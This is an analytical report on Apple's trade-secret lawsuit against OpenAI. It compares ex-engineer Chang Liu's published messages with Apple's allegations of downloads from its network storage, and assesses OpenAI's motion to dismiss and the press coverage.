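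The most serious allegation concerns Apple's network storage, which Liu found he could still open around 9 February. The complaint doesn't explain the authentication bug that let him in, but Apple objects that he failed to "delete the program that allowed the access", which suggests that software on one of his devices had stayed logged in. When Liu told Peng that his access was "so funny", she answered "I'm ready", but Apple doesn't say what she was ready for.

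Apple says that over the following weeks Liu selected and downloaded presentations, spreadsheets, PDFs and written work, much of it labeled confidential, and sent Peng links to Apple material. The compilation of more than a thousand pages covered work by Liu and others. The presentation on main circuit boards explained how to interpret Apple's test data and listed the equipment Apple uses, along with the faults each machine can diagnose. Some of this may have been Liu's own work, but his contract made no exception for that. He had agreed to hand over all documents "pertaining to your work at Apple" and to take no copies of anything confidential.

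The complaint gives only one date for Liu's use of the storage system, 9 February. Apple's August motion came with a declaration by a digital forensics specialist, Daniel Roffman, and Daring Fireball counts 37 documents accessed on five occasions, the last on 27 April. By then Liu had been at OpenAI for three months. Peng had left Apple on 16 April, so on that last occasion Liu can't have been helping her with her Apple work or preparing her for an OpenAI interview.

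### What Liu and his colleagues wrote

OpenAI shows Liu's messages in blue and gives the times in UTC, which was eight hours ahead of California that winter. The dates below are OpenAI's, so an evening exchange in California carries the next day's date.

The messages start on the morning of 22 January, Liu's last day, when he told a colleague, whom OpenAI calls Apple Employee #1, that they needed to talk at the office. That afternoon the two were copying files to a 64-gigabyte drive, although one of them put the total at "200 ish". They were still copying more than an hour later. Neither wrote who would keep the drive, but the rest of the conversation suggests that the copying was for Liu's old team.

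The next morning the colleague resumed copying, this time with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. The plan was to finish and then "click the sad button in workday", which seems to mean recording Liu's resignation in Apple's personnel software. Liu suggested also copying the other files in his "apple iCloud folder", which he said were mostly files other people had shared with him. About two hours later the colleague became nervous about a notification that a "Chang" had joined a travel spreadsheet. Liu didn't think he had that file and suggested it might be "the new Chang". The colleague decided to press the button before the transfer finished.

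An Apple employee apparently put off departure paperwork to get the files out. This partly supports OpenAI's complaint that Apple handles departures badly, though Apple doesn't attribute the February access to this delay.

On 27 January Liu wrote that his iCloud account could stay connected if the colleague needed more time. It was still Monday evening in California, the night before he was due to start at OpenAI. He advised the colleague to sign out of his iMessage account because "my new company stuff" might show up on "that laptop". The colleague apologized and promised not to look at anything else. On 30 January Liu noticed that the folder had disappeared from his iCloud. Later that day the colleague signed out of the account and told him "I said NO" when asked whether to keep a copy of his files.

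Liu comes across as considerate and fairly careful in these messages, since he offered files to his old team and warned the colleague about a practice that could cause trouble. But the warning also suggests he understood that an employee of one company shouldn't read another company's messages, and he wrote it only two weeks before he allegedly joked about opening Apple's storage. He had evidently left the laptop he mentioned at Apple, but that doesn't address the allegation that he kept another.

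The technical questions came on three days:

- **27 January:** The colleague asked about a decision on what to ship, and wrote that others could answer but "you are the best". Liu explained the decision, including how the schedule had affected it, and named someone in Austin who was working on a related matter.
- **14 February:** The colleague asked for a "brief refresh" on something Liu had once talked about, and for the name of an electrical engineer who might know more. Liu answered as well as he could and joked that the people who knew were "also in my court now", apparently meaning at OpenAI. The colleague then seems to have sent him an Apple schematic, which OpenAI has redacted, and teased him for not having documented the point on it.
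- **5 March:** The colleague asked whom to contact about a component that supplied power to other parts. Liu gave some names, mentioned a power diagram and said where to look in "our team box folder".

OpenAI writes that "Apple employees" reached out to Liu, but all these questions seem to come from the same person. On 5 March the colleague added two others to the conversation. One offered to put people in touch. The other wrote, two minutes after Liu's answer, that "this is highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The colleague thanked Liu and told the others to continue "internally". The objection therefore came from inside Apple, and it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that Apple routinely consulted its former engineers this way.

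### The dates compared

Apple added another allegation on 31 August, after its experts examined Liu's MacBook. According to a MacRumors report quoted in *Apple’s New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026), Apple said he had downloaded a circuit schematic in March and used it in a simulation. The table lists this allegation with the earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | What Apple alleges | What the published messages show |
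|---|---|---|
| 22–23 January | Liu keeps a laptop and tells Peng he has "another computer" | Liu and a colleague copy his work files |
| 27 January | No specific access | The colleague still has Liu's iCloud account open and asks about a shipping decision |
| 30–31 January | No specific access | The folder has gone from Liu's iCloud, and the colleague signs out of the account |
| Within weeks of his departure | Liu uses Peng's work computer | Nothing |
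| About 9 February | Liu finds he can open the network storage and tells Peng | Nothing |
| 14 February | Downloads over several weeks, with no date in the complaint for each | The colleague asks a technical question and apparently sends a schematic |
| 5 March | As above | Liu tells the colleague where to look in a team folder |
| March | Liu downloads a circuit schematic and uses it in a simulation | Nothing about a download or a simulation |
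| 27 April | Liu makes his last download | Nothing |

The messages could explain why Liu still had Apple files in his iCloud account in late January, and why he was discussing Apple's products with someone who worked there. They also indicate that he probably received at least one schematic without downloading it. That schematic is unlikely to be the one Apple says he used in the simulation, because Apple says he downloaded that one in March.

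The exchange on 5 March is the only one that may concern the storage system at the center of the case. Daring Fireball is "almost certain" that the outside company hosting the system is Box, a cloud storage service, but it says the messages are only about iCloud and seems to have overlooked Liu's reference to the "team box folder". If the guess about Box is right, Liu was directing a colleague to the same system he was allegedly downloading from.

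The exchange gives OpenAI a possible explanation for one visit. Liu took twelve minutes to answer, long enough to open the folder and check what was in it. But he wrote only that certain files "should be" there, which sounds more like he was answering from memory. If he did look, the message would also be evidence that he was using access he shouldn't have had. And the exchange wouldn't explain the visits on other dates, or why he needed to download anything to tell someone where a file was.

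OpenAI removed the names of the components and projects, and Roffman's declaration has significant redactions too, so people outside the case can't check whether any of the 37 documents dealt with what the colleague was asking about. Both companies should be able to check. If Liu had downloaded a relevant file minutes after a question about it, that would help him considerably, but OpenAI's post doesn't identify any such match.

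Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple's Trade-Secret Account* describes the messages as requests for technical details, file locations and help recalling earlier product decisions. None of these requests required Liu to keep a laptop or use Peng's computer, and no one in the published messages asked him to do either.

### A colleague's request and Apple's permission

Even a direct request for a file would not necessarily have given Liu the right to open Apple's storage. The confidentiality agreement he signed, as quoted in Apple's complaint, bars him from using or disclosing its confidential information "without the written consent of Apple", except as needed to do his job there. That job ended on 22 January, and an informal message from a coworker is probably not the company's written consent. Apple's employees also agree not to let anyone else use its confidential information,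 so the colleague who sent the schematic may have broken the rules as well.

OpenAI could argue that Liu acted in good faith. The colleague appears to have been responsible for processing his resignation, which suggests the colleague was a manager, and a former employee might reasonably assume that his old manager was allowed to ask about his old work. That is a decent defense of the conversations, but it doesn't easily cover the downloads, because the colleague wanted facts, names and locations, which Liu could give without taking any files. Except for the schematic, the useful information in these exchanges went from Liu back to Apple, while the downloads allegedly took Apple's files to someone working for a competitor.

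Liu's alleged advice to Peng about avoiding trouble with Apple's security team, and his suggestion that they talk on LINE, also make it less likely that he believed he had permission, since someone who thought Apple had approved his access would have little reason to worry about its security team. Still, Apple quotes his messages to Peng in fragments, and each side has chosen which of Liu's conversations to make public. On 13 October the judge ordered the defendants to hand over all of Liu and Peng's LINE conversations since 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Those full conversations would be better evidence of his intentions than anything OpenAI has published.

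### Personal iCloud accounts and residual access

OpenAI's argument about residual access has some support beyond the messages with Liu. On the day OpenAI published its post, The Information reported that Apple's lawyers had sent letters to some former Apple employees at OpenAI about confidential material in their possession. People familiar with the matter said many of them had the material because of an Apple policy and had not been trying to steal anything.

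According to the report Gruber quotes, Apple encourages new employees to use their existing personal Apple IDs for work. An iPhone can use only one primary Apple ID for all of iCloud's features, so employees who want to keep work and private life separate have to carry two phones. Most use their personal account instead. MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud File Sharing Left Ex-Employees With Access to Secret Documents* (2026) reports that Apple also gives employees two terabytes of iCloud storage, which they can merge with their own.

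When an employee leaves, Apple removes a managed folder of work files and cuts off the login for internal services such as Slack. But documents that colleagues shared outside that folder stay in the person's account, and iMessage conversations and their attachments can too. Gruber points out that an Apple ID belongs to a person and can have several email addresses. Somebody who loses an apple.com address keeps the account and anything shared with it.

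Former employees can therefore have Apple's documents without doing anything to get them. MacRumors reported that some said they were petrified to delete the files in case that attracted Apple's attention. Their fear is understandable, since deleting the files could look like destroying evidence, even though keeping them may breach their contracts.

In response, Apple told The Information, "Nothing in the filing relates to documents shared by, or stored in, iCloud." It also said it doesn't bring legal claims against people who accidentally keep documents in their personal accounts. But in a footnote in its August motion, quoted by Daring Fireball, Apple says it also wants to find out what Liu accessed through iCloud and his other personal accounts. The published messages could still become relevant if Apple adds claims about those files.

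For now, the iCloud problem is a much better defense for the people who received letters than for Liu. His experience suggests that part of Apple's process worked, since the folder was gone from his iCloud by 30 January, ten days before he allegedly got into the network storage.

OpenAI can fairly answer that Apple was responsible for both problems. *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in a filing on 31 August, called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and accused Apple of using its own "sloppy procedures" to blame others. Poor security could weaken Apple's claim that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but it isn't permission to access the files. AppleInsider consulted an attorney for *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026), which predicted that the argument probably wouldn't work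 out well for OpenAI.

### How Apple obtained Liu's messages

The messages in Apple's July complaint came from devices Apple owned. Apple says it found the "so funny" message on a colleague's work laptop, evidently Peng's. According to Apple, Liu suggested using LINE because he realized that using work devices was risky.

Mixing personal accounts with work computers can therefore leave a former employee with Apple's documents, and Apple with that person's private messages on a machine it owns. Liu noticed the danger in January, when he asked his colleague to sign out of iMessage but was happy to leave the files connected.

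In August, Liu's lawyers handed over the MacBook he had used after leaving Apple, 9to5Mac reported. Apple had issued it to him, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*, so the handover supports the July allegation that he had kept a company laptop. OpenAI had not mentioned a laptop in its post three or four weeks earlier.

Apple says Liu had used the circuit schematic on a Mac mini that later synced with the MacBook. He allegedly ran the simulation in LTspice, an electrical engineering tool, and told people it was for power conversion development work. Gizmodo reports that he allegedly had an AI agent run the simulations. If Apple is right, Liu used one of its files for his new job in the same month that he told a former colleague where to find things.

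Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) also quotes Apple's claim that the MacBook shows Liu "and others at OpenAI were well-aware" of his access to Apple's storage. If true, this would seriously weaken OpenAI's argument that former employees have files they don't want or don't know about, and it could help Apple connect OpenAI to Liu's conduct. Commenting on the new filing, Tsai wrote that there seemed to be a lot of evidence against Liu, "but Apple is suing OpenAI". How much the claim adds to Apple's case depends on who the others were and what they knew.

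The two sides disagree about what happened after Liu learned that Apple was investigating him. According to Bot Mutiny's report on the judge's October order, Apple's expert concluded that in June, the month before the lawsuit, Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more. Restoring a device usually means erasing it and reinstalling its software. The defendants replied that Apple doesn't argue that either of them deleted or restored anything. Their expert found no evidence that Liu had used an alleged trade secret file with any AI platform. That finding addresses the claim about an AI agent, but Liu could have run an LTspice simulation without one.

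*Apple challenges OpenAI's forensic analysis in trade secrets case* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple disputed the defendants' analysis in September and asked for its own experts to review the underlying copies of the devices. Liu has also filed a declaration about device wiping and AI experiments. In the October order, Judge Edward Davila declined to decide which experts were right about whether anyone had destroyed evidence, but he accepted Apple's concern that logs and metadata could be lost.

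## What did OpenAI argue in its motion to dismiss, and how did Apple answer?

OpenAI argued that Apple had not identified a protectable trade secret, had not plausibly alleged that any defendant misappropriated one, and had not shown any harm. Apple answered that its complaint was specific enough and that OpenAI wanted the judge to settle factual disputes far too early. The defendants filed their motion on 5 August 2026, Apple filed its opposition on 19 August, and the defendants replied a week later. It is unclear whether Judge Edward Davila had ruled on the motion by early December.

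Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a plaintiff must eventually prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage. OpenAI's grounds for dismissal correspond to these requirements, but Apple doesn't have to prove any of them yet. At this stage, a judge dismisses a claim only if it lacks a valid legal theory or enough alleged facts to support one, according to a ruling from the same district court, *Cisco Systems, Inc. et al v. Chung et al*, published by Justia. OpenAI argues that Apple alleged too few facts.

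### From the post to the motion

In the motion, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Apple had filed the lawsuit "without adequate investigation" and, borrowing a phrase from Apple's own complaint, that the complaint was "rotten to its core", according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) reports that the defendants called the suit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" when they moved to dismiss it. Those words come from the opening of OpenAI's post, and other outlets that quoted the motion don't attribute them to it, so the word "careless" may not appear in the motion.

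OpenAI's motion repeated the post's argument about residual access, this time calling it "latent access". Its lawyers wrote that Apple could not turn "the foreseeable consequences of its own systems and policies" into evidence of theft, Axios reported. They also objected that Apple had read personal iMessages left on company devices.

OpenAI's denial was slightly weaker in the motion than in its post. In the post, OpenAI wrote that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. In the motion, as Reuters quoted it in KSL's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of Apple's trade secrets lawsuit*, OpenAI says it has "no use, need or desire" for them because it is building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple". The quoted words don't deny that OpenAI has the secrets.

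OpenAI also called the case a "baseless and pretextual lawsuit" meant to make up for Apple's troubles with retaining staff and with AI. Apple's alleged motive has little legal weight, since a company with bad motives can still have a good claim. Axios counted nearly 50 variations of the word "fail" in the motion, but some of those are standard legal language, since motions to dismiss argue that a complaint fails to state a claim.

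### Identifying the secrets

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Apple had described only "generalized product development categories", which they said could not survive a motion to dismiss. Their reply gave component architecture, confidential testing data, proprietary manufacturing processes and supplier relationships as examples. They argued that Apple had to connect three points: what the secret was, why it qualified for protection, and how a particular defendant had improperly acquired, disclosed or used that same secret. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit tossed* quotes them as writing that Apple never "completes that chain".

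Apple insisted that its complaint was about "specific individuals taking specific Apple trade secrets in specific ways". 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit* reports that Apple accused OpenAI of reducing those secrets to "mere 'supplier relationships'" and then questioning whether all such relationships were confidential. Apple also argued that describing a secret in detail in the complaint would give it away, because complaints are public documents.

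Apple cited *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California's trade secrets statute requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before discovery on them begins. The trial judge in *Quintara* had imposed a similar requirement in a case under the federal act, and struck out most of the plaintiff's claimed secrets for failing to meet it. The Ninth Circuit held that the federal act contains no such requirement, and that whether a plaintiff has been specific enough is a question of fact, usually for trial or summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial). Apple argued that the same question in its own case should therefore wait, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit*.

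*Quintara* may also help explain why Apple sued only under the federal act, since a claim under California's statute would probably have exposed Apple to the state's requirement. But the decision concerned discovery, and a complaint has usually survived a motion to dismiss by then, so Apple still has to allege something a judge can recognize as a trade secret.

Courts have differed on how much detail that takes. In a ruling published by Justia, a judge in the same district accepted a list of categories, including test and validation methods for the materials and parts of a wireless accessory connector. The judge thought the list gave the defendant enough notice, and that demanding more could force the plaintiff to make its secrets public. The judge quoted a 1968 California decision, *Diodes v. Franzen*, in which the court warned against making a plaintiff "destroy the very thing for which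 he sought protection".

Orrick's *Pleading "Sufficient Particularity"* (2019) describes a stricter ruling in a suit brought by the treadmill company AlterG. That court required enough detail to separate the secret from general knowledge in the trade and to show the defendant "at least the boundaries within which the secret lies". It found that AlterG had described its pricing and marketing strategy in enough detail, but it wanted more detail about the company's technical secrets, which are the kind Apple's case mostly depends on.

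Apple would have a strong case on some of its secrets even under the stricter test. One is a specific document that Apple says Liu downloaded, a presentation on how it manufactures and tests its main circuit boards. Apple also claims that the knowledge of how all its categories fit together is a secret "in its own right", but that claim has hardly any boundaries. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss everything, though a judge could keep the claim over the presentation and dismiss or narrow the broader one.

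The defendants also argued that Apple had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In their reply, they pointed out that Liu's login had kept working after he left. They added that Apple employees had asked him to help find files and had used his credentials to download documents. According to iClarified, they said this alone required dismissal. Apple called the argument "not credible".

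The working login is embarrassing for Apple, but the law requires only reasonable security, and Apple had also described several other precautions. Whether the flaw outweighs those precautions depends partly on how rare it was, which a judge can't determine from the complaint. As Apple noted in its opposition, the complaint doesn't cover what Apple employees did with Liu's account.

### Liu's downloads

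In the motion, OpenAI repeated its defense that Liu was helping former colleagues. It also suggested that his downloads could have come from device syncing he didn't know about, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple urges judge not to dismiss its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*. In their reply, the defendants argued that Apple employees had directed the downloads for Apple's benefit.

Lawyers may offer alternative explanations, but these are hard to combine. Liu can't have downloaded the same file both at a colleague's direction and without knowing about it. The claim that he didn't know is also hard to square with his message to Peng, which Fortune (2026) quotes more fully: "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny".

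Apple responded that its complaint concerned the downloads from its network storage, not Liu's answers to questions from his "former manager". This response confirms that the colleague in the published messages was that manager. "A manager's transition question is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository", Apple wrote. It added that the defendants had cited nothing to suggest that anyone at Apple knew of or approved the downloads.

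The defendants replied that Liu had sent the "so funny" message to someone who worked at Apple at the time, after a colleague had asked him for help finding documents. Peng, the recipient, did work at Apple then. But the messages OpenAI published contain no request before 9 February for anything in the network storage. Until then, his manager was copying files from Liu's iCloud account and asking about a shipping decision. Either the defendants have a request they haven't published, or they overstated what the published requests asked for.

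OpenAI's stronger argument was that Apple did not allege that Liu "ever disclosed a file to OpenAI" or used one in the company's hardware work, according to the motion quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI asks for Apple’s trade secrets lawsuit to be dismissed*. This could help OpenAI a lot, because Apple must connect the company to what Liu took, but it doesn't help Liu much, because improperly acquiring a secret is enough to make him liable.

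### Tan's interviews

In its motion, OpenAI addressed job interviews, which it had not mentioned in its post. It argued that Tan had followed standard industry recruiting practice, and that anybody could buy the parts he asked candidates to bring. In their reply, the defendants wrote that bringing "shipped" parts, meaning parts from products already on sale, is a common and harmless way for applicants to discuss their work.

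That defense is reasonable for the objects themselves, since reverse engineering a product on sale is legal. Apple answered that Tan had told a woman then working at Apple to bring "some parts" she had worked on, such as batteries, logic boards and shields, for "show and tell" in front of OpenAI's hardware team, and that he was not asking for parts anyone can buy. Apple argued that nobody needs show and tell for products already "in the public domain".

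Both descriptions could fit the same part, because an engineer may well have worked on a battery that later shipped. The more valuable secret would then be her explanation of why Apple designed the battery that way and what it had tried before. Apple doesn't know what candidates said in those interviews, so it has to ask the judge to infer it.

Apple argued that the judge should conclude, at this stage, that Tan "solicited and obtained" confidential information. Its best support for that inference is the candidate who was taking screenshots and downloading files on a secret project a few hours before Tan asked about that project. The defendants objected that Apple was filling gaps with assumptions. "Pre-interview downloading becomes assumed disclosure during the interview", they wrote, and a question about a project becomes proof that Tan received a secret. They said the rules do not "permit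 speculation to substitute for the missing act of misappropriation".

This is probably the closest dispute in the briefs. The timing makes it easy to believe that the candidate expected to be useful and that Tan wanted to hear about the project. The complaint is less clear about what Tan learned, and merely asking would not be misappropriation.

OpenAI may have weakened its motion by calling its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. Apple cited that phrase and argued that Ninth Circuit precedent lets a case proceed when both explanations are plausible. The appeals court did say so in *Starr v. Baca* (2011), but it qualified the rule in *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), holding that facts merely consistent with a plaintiff's theory are not enough if an innocent explanation fits them just as well. Apple therefore needs details that count against the innocent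 explanation, such as the screenshots.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Tan had kept Apple's document on departures to help new hires follow Apple's security procedures or get around them. A judge can't choose between those accounts without evidence. Even if Apple is right, a guide to exit procedures has little to do with the hardware secrets in Apple's lawsuit, though it would make the people using it look less innocent.

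### Evidence from outside the complaint

OpenAI attached documents to its motion, including text messages, a website that lists Apple's code names, and its own interview guide. Apple objected to all of them as "improper extrinsic evidence". Extrinsic evidence is material from outside the complaint, which a judge normally may not consider when deciding a motion to dismiss.

The rule exists because the other side has not yet had a chance to test such material. OpenAI chose which of Liu's messages to publish, and Apple would have to wait for discovery to question him about them and demand the rest. If a defendant could win dismissal with documents it had selected, it could end a case before the plaintiff saw the ones it had left out.

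The two main exceptions allow a judge to consider documents that the complaint refers to extensively or depends on, and facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. The code-name website has the best chance under the second exception. A judge might accept that the names were on a public website without accepting that the site was accurate. This would help OpenAI a little by suggesting that Tan did not need inside information to use a name, but a project can remain secret after its name has leaked.

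The messages with Liu's manager fit neither exception well. Apple did not base its claims on that conversation, and the two sides disagree about what it means. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) against letting defendants use these exceptions to replace the plaintiff's version of events with their own. Apple similarly complained that OpenAI's motion contained attorney argument and "implausible explanations" for the defendants' conduct.

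So the messages were much more useful in OpenAI's post than in its motion. A reader of the post can compare them with Apple's allegations and decide whom to believe, which a judge isn't allowed to do on a motion to dismiss. The judge can consider the messages when ruling on Apple's request for an injunction, because both sides submit evidence on that request.

The same rule limits Apple, which announced its findings from Liu's MacBook on 31 August, five days after the defendants' reply. Apple's claim that he used one of its schematics in a simulation would counter OpenAI's argument that the complaint alleges no use, but Apple would have to add the claim to an amended complaint before it could count against the motion.

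### Connecting the company to its employees

The defendants argued that Apple had no case against OpenAI or io Products even if it had one against Liu or Tan. They said Apple never alleged in its complaint that anyone at either company received a specific trade secret in an interview. They objected that, in Apple's account, one person's alleged conduct "somehow" became acquisition or use by another.

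Judge Davila accepted a similar argument when Apple sued Rivos, a chip start-up, and some of the engineers Rivos had hired from Apple. According to the law firm Proskauer, he partly granted the defendants' motion to dismiss, finding that Apple had not adequately alleged how the employees' misappropriation could be attributed to Rivos or how Rivos had approved it.

Apple has a stronger basis this time for attributing the alleged conduct to OpenAI. Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and he was allegedly interviewing people for jobs on his own team, so OpenAI would have difficulty treating those interviews as a private matter. Apple also alleges that recruiters asked candidates for slides, prototypes and design files. Liu's downloads are harder to attribute to the company. Apple says he made them while developing hardware for OpenAI, but the July complaint contains little to suggest that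 his managers asked for the files or knew about them.

The metal-finishing episode is the allegation that most directly involves OpenAI as a company, and the defendants attacked it on different grounds. Apple says OpenAI and its associates led a supplier to believe that Apple had approved the work. According to iClarified, the defendants argued that this amounts to an accusation of fraud, for which Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules requires more detail than usual. A plaintiff generally has to say who made the false statement, what it was, and when and where it was made. Apple gave neither the supplier's name nor a date, so this objection could succeed. But the defect would be one of the easier ones to fix, since Apple presumably knows which supplier it means.

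### The dismissal of xAI's lawsuit

The xAI case, which OpenAI had recently won in the same district, began in September 2025. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. Two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly took source code and other material while accepting their new jobs.

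Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to the departures without showing any misconduct by OpenAI. A legal commentary on Mondaq concluded that a plaintiff must point to conduct by the hiring company itself, not only to what its recruits did before joining. xAI filed an amended complaint in March, which Lin dismissed on 15 June without permission to amend it again. She found that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

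The June ruling bears directly on Tan's interviews. xAI had argued that OpenAI was trying to induce theft when it asked about Li's past projects and tried to decide where he would fit best. Lin called such steps "routine". If they were enough to show inducement, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

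Much of what Apple alleges goes beyond that. Tan allegedly asked candidates about unannounced products by code name, and he knew what sort of work they were doing because he had recently run product design at Apple. He also allegedly asked for physical parts, which an applicant doesn't need to describe a past job. OpenAI's staff allegedly coached people on how to leave Apple. Liu's alleged downloads took place after he joined OpenAI, whereas xAI's former employees allegedly took its code as they were leaving. xAI's case also didn't involve a supplier like the one that allegedly carried out Apple's process for OpenAI.

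The ruling still helps OpenAI with the weaker parts of the complaint. Apple gains little by citing the number of former employees, 400, or by objecting that interviewers asked engineers how they chose components. Apple also faces xAI's main difficulty, showing what OpenAI knew about the material its new employees had, and in July it had little evidence of that.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple’s trade-secrets case thrown out* predicted that OpenAI would be keen to invoke the xAI decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI did. Press accounts of the motion and the reply, even detailed ones, don't mention a citation to it, and neither do accounts of Apple's opposition. It would be surprising if OpenAI's lawyers had left the decision out, but it would not bind Judge Davila, because district judges don't have to follow each other's rulings.

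### Harm and the contract claims

Finally, OpenAI argued that Apple "fails to plausibly allege any injury or ongoing harm". The defendants called Apple's statements about harm mostly boilerplate. They also cited the February emails again, arguing that a company suffering continuing harm would not have waited months after its lawyer wrote to the wrong person.

The delay is a fair criticism of Apple's urgency, but a weak reason to dismiss the case. Apple doesn't have to show that it has already lost sales. Threatened damage can be enough for a claim, and the act lets a plaintiff recover what a defendant gained from a secret or a reasonable royalty for using it. OpenAI had not released its device when Apple sued, so if it was building the device with Apple's methods, most of the harm would have come later.

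The defendants also argued that if Apple's federal claim failed, Judge Davila should dismiss its claims that Liu and Tan broke their employment agreements. Those contract claims are under state law. A federal court can hear them alongside a related federal claim, under supplemental jurisdiction, but may decline to keep them if the federal claim fails. The defendants said Apple had not addressed this point in its opposition. After such a dismissal, Apple could have taken the contract claims to a state court, although Liu's agreement sends most disputes to arbitration.

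In the reply, the defendants asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would prevent Apple from bringing the same claims again. That was an ambitious request for a first complaint. Even xAI got a second attempt, and Apple could fix several of the defects OpenAI describes, such as the unnamed supplier, by adding facts.

### The fate of the motion

The court had scheduled a hearing on the motion for 1 October. No known press report from then until early December mentions a ruling or a withdrawal by OpenAI, so the motion may have remained pending.

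A remark by the judge suggests that he was unlikely to dismiss the whole case. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported on 15 October that he said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. To do that, he would have to think Apple was likely to win on at least one claim, and such a claim should survive a motion to dismiss. He could still dismiss other claims, such as the one against io Products.

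OpenAI's later filings don't settle the question. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that on 14 October OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate one of its former employees and possibly file counterclaims. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that it countersued on 27 November. Defendants usually bring counterclaims in their formal answer to a complaint, and they usually wait to answer until a judge has denied their motion to dismiss. But a defendant can also answer while its motion is pending, withdraw the motion, or agree on a different timetable with the other side.

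## How did the press report the response, and what did Apple say publicly?

Most outlets reported OpenAI's post as a counterattack backed by documents. Several repeated its claim that Apple's lawyers had emailed the wrong person, but those outlets did not mention the earlier email addressed to OpenAI's general counsel. Some also noted that the documents did not refute Apple's main accusations, and writers who specialize in Apple were mostly unimpressed. Apple said very little outside court. It did not immediately respond to Fortune on 4 August, referred Bloomberg to a July statement, and otherwise replied mainly through its filings.

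### Coverage of the post

Several early reports used the word "receipts", slang for proof, to describe the documents OpenAI published. It appeared in Fortune, The Verge's *OpenAI drags Apple’s lawsuit into the court of public opinion*, Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI getting this wrong?* and iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Shoots Back at Apple Lawsuit by Publishing iMessage Receipts*. The word favors OpenAI because it implies that the documents settle something. The Verge was more critical in its next sentence, calling them "cherry-picked communications".

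The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs* led with the texts Apple employees had kept sending Liu. HotHardware put OpenAI's insult in its headline, *OpenAI Blasts 'Careless' Apple Lawsuit In Fiery Public Response*, and the Washington Examiner led with Apple's admission about the misdirected email.

| Outlet | The "wrong person" claim | Other use of the documents | Apple's side |
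|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Attributes it to OpenAI, without Gross's explanation | Describes the messages largely in OpenAI's terms | Quotes the injunction motion; asked Apple for comment |
| Washington Examiner | Repeats it in the headline, but explains that only the second email went astray | Goes through the emails one by one; skips Liu's messages | Quotes the motion at length on the emails |
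| SiliconANGLE | Reports that Apple has acknowledged it | Quotes none of them | Summarizes the complaint and the motion |
| The Decoder | States it as fact | Quotes Liu's messages, one under the wrong name | Summarizes the complaint |
| iPhone in Canada | Attributes it to OpenAI, then quotes Gross's explanation | Quotes emails and messages at length | A few lines |
| HotHardware | Reports that Apple has conceded it | Quotes none of them | Summarizes the complaint; suspects Apple of trying to slow a rival |
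| Tech Brew | States it as fact | Summarizes both sets | Summarizes the complaint and the motion |

The "wrong person" claim was the easiest to check, because OpenAI had published the emails on the same page. The Washington Examiner evidently read them alongside Apple's motion, and its account of February is the most accurate of these, despite its headline. Heisler's account, for BGR, is the least accurate. He concluded that, from OpenAI's perspective, the company "had absolutely no idea" Apple was concerned about trade secrets until the day it sued. But the subject line of Gross's first email to Chang had mentioned confidential information.

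Fortune attributed OpenAI's claims to OpenAI and balanced them with Apple's warning that Apple could be competing "against its own trade secret technologies". It also reported OpenAI's statement that Apple had said it was "resolving any issues". The published email uses those words about Wang's offer to cooperate, which Fortune did not mention.

Reporters had more trouble with Liu's messages, which are long, heavily redacted and only loosely related to what Apple accuses him of. Tech Brew wrote that they made his conduct look less "surreptitious", but Apple had used that word for his downloads, which the messages don't show. The Decoder called the messages and the email blunders compelling reading, but wrote that they did not refute the claim that OpenAI encouraged new hires to bring proprietary information with them. Channel Insider also found that the records supported only some of OpenAI's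 rebuttal.

The most sympathetic reading came from Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *OpenAI vs Apple text messages reveal something about Apple*. He thought the messages showed a company that had lost knowledgeable people and an employee who missed one of them, rather than espionage. That description is fair, and Ulanoff added that Liu could simply have declined to talk about Apple's products. He also guessed at the redacted text and concluded that much of the discussion was about silicon-carbon batteries for the next iPhone, though nothing in the published text supports that.

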